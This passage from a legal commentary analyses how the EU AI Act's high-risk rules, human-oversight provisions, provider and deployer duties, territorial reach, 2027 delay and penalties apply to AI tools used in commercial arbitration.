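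The European Commission reads all four narrowly. It does not count ranking documents by usefulness as a narrow procedural task, so a tribunal that ran the parties' exhibits through ranking software might be using a high-risk system. Counsel could use the same technique on their client's files without coming under point 8(a). A tool that recommends a result in the particular case does not count as preparatory. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption by dividing a product into modules that look harmless, because the Commission considers their combined effect. The exemption never covers profiling, so it probably would not cover software that used personal data to score a witness's reliability.

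Under the second condition, it matters whether the arbitrator writes the reasons before using AI. An arbitrator who writes them and then asks for a clearer version is using an exempt kind of tool, but one who types six bullet points and asks for the reasoning is closer to the first row of the table, even if the bullet points contain the result.

It also allows a safeguard against omissions. A tool could compare a finished award with the file and point out an exhibit that the tribunal forgot, as long as the provider kept the tool from suggesting what the exhibit proves.

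Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. Under the May draft, they must document their reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database, which an arbitrator could consult before buying. If a national market surveillance authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

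### What the provider has to do

The provider's main duties begin before the sale and last for as long as the system is in use.

| Article | Duty | For an award-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Test whether it overlooks handwritten or foreign-language exhibits |
| 10 | Manage training and test data, including possible bias | Check whether past awards were harsher on small firms |
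| 11 and 12 | Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Record which version produced which draft |
| 13 | Supply instructions that explain capabilities and limits | Say that it has been tested only on construction cases |
| 14 | Design the system for effective human oversight | Link each finding to the exhibit behind it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Give an error rate and explain what counts as an error |
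| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Study how arbitrators correct the drafts |

Articles 13 and 15 of the Act would require a provider to state its system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The AAA, by contrast, has not published an error rate for its AI Arbitrator. The instructions go to the deployer, so the arbitrator would receive the figures but the parties might not.

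Article 20 also requires the provider to correct a system that does not comply and to inform its deployers. In the earlier example, where an update ignored text inside images in 40 cases, the provider would have to warn the arbitrators if the fault breached the Act's requirements. It might also have to report a serious incident to the authorities. But the Act would not require the provider to contact the roofer who lost because of the fault, and would not reopen the award.

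The provider of a system under point 8 carries out its own conformity assessment, with no independent body involved. An institution that supplied a decision tool would therefore assess that tool itself, though an authority could later demand to see the paperwork.

The meaning of "appropriate" accuracy is still unclear. A provider that follows the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A vendor designing an award-drafting tool today has to judge accuracy and oversight for itself.

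### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant. It must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines that term, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

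These rules seem to have been written with companies and public bodies in mind. A company can appoint a trained employee to supervise its software, but a sole arbitrator is the deployer, user and overseer at once, and nobody else in the case has the authority to tell them they are relying on the software too much.

The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short for arbitration, because if an arbitrator asks the system for a summary in January and issues the award in November, the minimum period ends before the losing party has anything to challenge. The sensible reading is that the arbitrator should keep the logs until the deadline for a challenge has passed. The vendor of an online product may hold the logs, so the arbitrator needs a right to export them.

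The Act gives the parties fairly few rights. Under article 26(11), a deployer must tell natural persons, meaning individual people, when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A sole trader would probably qualify, but two companies in a shipping dispute would not. Appleton also relies on article 86, which entitles some affected people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, and argues that it supports disclosure to the parties. That is a reasonable policy argument, but the legal right is narrower, because the person has to consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that only lost money might struggle to use it.

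### Article 14, line by line

Article 14 is the Act's provision on human oversight, and it is addressed mainly to the provider.

**Paragraph 1** requires the system to be designed, including with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A draft award that links each finding to the relevant exhibit would help. A PDF without those links would be hard to defend, because checking it would take almost as long as writing it.

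**Paragraph 2** aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. In arbitration, the fundamental right most obviously at risk is the right to a fair hearing. If a tool writes awards, an arbitrator signing one without reading it is surely foreseeable misuse.

Under **paragraph 3**, the oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could keep the draft locked until the arbitrator has recorded a provisional view, and also tell the arbitrator to read every exhibit on a disputed point.

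**Paragraph 4** lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | Difficulty in arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | An arbitrator with four cases a year will not see a pattern of errors |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | In experiments, warnings alone did not prevent it |
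| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | "Likely" in a draft may look like a measured probability when it is only a choice of word |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | A fixed fee and a short deadline make rewriting a draft expensive for the arbitrator |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system | A stop button adds little when nothing takes effect before the signature |

**Paragraph 5** requires at least two people to confirm a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. A sole arbitrator would not need a second reviewer.

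The list in Article 14(4) is sensible, but it covers only what the overseer is able to do. Even if a provider makes every error easy to find, an arbitrator may not look for any. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers should catch, so a provider could comply without ever testing reviewers with planted mistakes.

Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions require the arbitrator to check the cited exhibits before signing, an arbitrator who skips the check breaches the Act. An instruction to "review outputs carefully" would be much harder to enforce because it is vague. The wording of the instructions could therefore improve oversight more than most of article 14 does.

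### How a user can become the provider

Under article 25, a deployer or anyone else takes on the provider's duties by putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or by substantially modifying one. The same applies if they change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The first situation could easily arise in arbitration, for example if an institution licensed a drafting tool and offered it to tribunals under its own brand. The institution would become the provider even though it had written none of the code, although the European Commission notes that a contract with the vendor can allocate the obligations differently. The second might arise if a law firm retrained a drafting tool on its own collection of awards. The third is the most uncertain, and the Commission is preparing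 separate guidelines on article 25.

### Whether an arbitration institution is an "ADR body"

The Act does not define an ADR body. In paragraph 429 of the draft, the Commission gives as examples commercial arbitration institutions and investment dispute bodies that "resolve disputes between businesses". Arbitration lawyers quickly objected that an institution usually administers a case and does not decide it.

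On 23 July, the last day of the consultation, sixteen international arbitration institutions (2026) wrote jointly to the Commission. Their strongest argument is that the Commission should treat them like the bodies that manage and support the courts without judging cases. The Commission leaves those bodies out elsewhere in the draft, and the institutions do the same work for tribunals. They asked the Commission to limit the high-risk class to AI that the tribunal, or someone on its behalf, uses in deciding the case, which would exclude AI for the institutions' own administrative services. They also pointed out that investment disputes are not disputes between businesses, because the respondent is typically a state.

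Scherer makes the same two criticisms in the Wolters Kluwer post. Scherer also signed the letter for the LCIA, so the post is not independent support, but the criticisms are still sound. Defining the body as the institution would impose duties on an office that does administrative work such as sending invoices. It would also create doubt about arbitrations that no institution administers, where the arbitrators may be the only "body".

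Appleton, who had written to the Commission six days earlier, agrees that scheduling and case management should not make an institution a deployer. But an institution can also build a tool that helps to decide cases, and Appleton gives the AAA's AI Arbitrator as an example. Appleton argues that the institution is then the provider, the human who adopts the output is the deployer, and the duties of each depend on the function it performs.

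The joint letter does not discuss this situation, although the AAA's international arm was among the signatories. The two proposals are compatible, because the institutions were arguing about which systems count as high-risk and Appleton about who provides them. An arbitrator uses the AI Arbitrator to decide a case, so it would be high-risk under either proposal. But the final guidelines should still include Appleton's point. Without it, an institution could quote a sentence about administrative services and claim that its drafting tool was such a service.

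Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira would go much further and exempt commercial arbitration from the high-risk rules, fully or in part. They show that the EU has traditionally left commercial arbitration procedure to the parties, national law and the arbitration community, while regulating consumer disputes more closely. The AI Act departs from that approach by applying rigid duties to a process that parties are supposed to be free to shape, and confidentiality makes those duties hard to enforce.

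The Act does conflict with party autonomy. Two large companies might agree to a cheap AI-drafted award and decide that they need no logs or accuracy figures, but their agreement would not release the provider or the arbitrator from the Act. It is hard to see whom the rules would protect in that case. The objection is weaker for a roofer with an $18,000 claim and no lawyer, whose dispute is also commercial. A partial exemption for parties who have lawyers and expressly choose it would answer most of the objection and still protect the roofer.

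### Four uses of AI under the draft

#### An arbitrator with a general chatbot

Suppose the president of the Brazilian tribunal lives in Paris and asks a general chatbot whether the engineer's e-mail was notice under the contract. The president is asking it to apply law to facts, but its classification under the AI Act depends first on how the vendor describes the chatbot.

If the vendor presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose advertising promotes that use. The vendor would be the provider, and the president would be a deployer with the duties in article 26.

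If the vendor has clearly excluded such uses everywhere, the president may be in a worse position. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that someone who uses a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Harvey for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. The president would then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system that another company built. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help, but not if that provider clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

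A good argument against this result is that the Act distinguishes foreseeable misuse from a system's intended purpose, and a single question to a chatbot looks like misuse. Changing the purpose should require something more lasting, such as setting up the chatbot to draft awards and sharing it with colleagues. The Commission has also written that the circumstances in which a judge uses a system do not decide its classification. Appleton, by contrast, would treat a general assistant as high-risk once an arbitrator relies on it for the decision. Until the Commission settles the point, arbitrators should not use general chatbots on the merits.

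#### A tribunal with a vendor's award-drafting tool

This is the clearest of the four cases. The tool is high-risk, the vendor is the provider, and an arbitrator who uses it is a deployer.

A three-member tribunal still has to work out who "uses" the AI system. If only the chairman opens the software and the other two edit the draft it produces, the chairman is plainly a deployer, but the others may not be. If the chairman's law firm bought the subscription and controls how its lawyers use it, the firm may be a deployer as well. The tribunal could avoid confusion by recording in its first procedural order who reads the instructions, keeps the logs and reports faults.

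Reporting faults could also reveal confidential information. The vendor needs to know that its tool misread an exhibit, but the arbitrator cannot simply forward the exhibit. A short description, such as "the tool ignored text in a scanned image", would usually be enough for a first report and reveals nothing about the parties.

#### An institution with its own tool

The AAA supplies the AI Arbitrator under its own name, so it would be the provider if the Act applied, even though other companies helped to build the tool. Article 25(4) would require the AAA and the companies that supply the system's components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the AAA needs to comply.

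The arbitrator who uses the draft would be a deployer, as Appleton says. The AAA might be one too, because its software summarises the parties' submissions and chooses the arbitrator before that arbitrator starts work. Choosing an arbitrator by specialisation and workload would be an administrative task if a separate program did it. Within a larger system, the task would stay outside the high-risk category only if it were genuinely separable from the rest.

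Some institutional work does not fit neatly into either category. The ICC, for example, could use AI to look for gaps when it reviews draft awards. This is more than administration because it concerns the content of the award. Software that only flagged the draft's failure to deal with a counterclaim would resemble the Commission's exempt example, but software that proposed how to decide the counterclaim would not.

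#### Counsel's research

Software for parties and their lawyers is outside point 8(a), because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judge or tribunal. Scherer and Appleton agree. Document review and party-appointed experts are also outside it, but a tribunal-appointed expert would probably be covered. The high-risk rules therefore do not cover invented citations in lawyers' briefs, which are among the best-documented AI failures in legal practice. Courts, tribunals and professional regulators have to deal with those.

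Suppose a vendor advertises a research tool to both law firms and arbitrators, and the tool suggests how precedents apply to a set of facts. The advertising to arbitrators could make the tool high-risk, and article 26, which applies to deployers of high-risk systems, has no exception for counsel. A law firm might then have to keep logs for a use that the Commission did not mean to cover. The final guidelines could fix this in one sentence, or the vendor could sell separate editions to law firms and arbitrators.

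Law firms have a lighter duty that covers AI of every kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who use AI on their behalf. The original Act had required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The phrase "on their behalf" could cover staff at an outsourced review company, so a firm should at least ask how that company trains them.

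### Reach outside the EU

The Act covers deployers who are established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". In the Brazilian case, the Act covers the president in Paris even though the arbitration is seated in Singapore. Whether it covers a co-arbitrator who lives in São Paulo depends on where the output is used, and the Commission's draft does not explain how to apply that test to an award.

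Appleton proposes looking at where the arbitrator lives or is established, and ignoring the seat. That works well, because a seat is a legal choice and the participants may never go there. Appleton would also count output as used in the EU if it materially shapes reasoning that someone later relies on or enforces there.

The second part is too broad if it depends on later events. When the São Paulo arbitrator asks for a draft, nobody may know that the losing party will open a bank account in Frankfurt. To be safe, every arbitrator in the world would have to comply in every case. Recital 22 supports a narrower reading, because it refers to output *intended* for use in the EU. An arbitrator could apply that test when asking for the draft, for example by checking whether a party is based in the EU or has known assets there.

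### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The regulation that amended them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its entry into force as 27 July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The European Union said late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

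Sixteen extra months is a fairly short time in arbitration. A tribunal appointed in early 2027 could still be drafting its award that December, so it should choose a tool whose vendor expects to comply by then.

Older tools may have longer to comply. Under article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The cut-off in the 2024 text was 2 August 2026, but vendors should check the amended version before relying on that date. Replacing the underlying language model could well be a significant change, so a frequently updated product may not keep the exception for long.

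### Penalties and the effect on an award

Article 99 allows fines for breaches of the main provider and deployer duties of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. National laws set the detailed rules.

A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million, while the limit for one with a turnover of €4 million would be €120,000. If the authorities treated a self-employed arbitrator with €300,000 in annual fees as a small business, the limit would be €9,000. Losing future appointments would probably hurt the arbitrator more than a fine of that size.

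Because arbitrations are usually confidential, an authority will rarely hear about a breach, such as an arbitrator's missing logs, unless a party complains. Any fine would go to the state and would not compensate that party.

A breach of the Act would not in itself make an award invalid, so the losing party would have to use one of the ordinary grounds for setting it aside or refusing enforcement, most likely public policy. In the *Eco Swiss* case, which Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira discuss, the Court of Justice held that a breach of EU competition law could justify annulling an award. A party might argue that the AI Act should be treated the same way, but no court is known to have accepted this. The argument would be weak if the breach were only a missing log or an outdated manual. If the arbitrator had let the software decide, the party would have a better argument under the existing rules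 on delegation.
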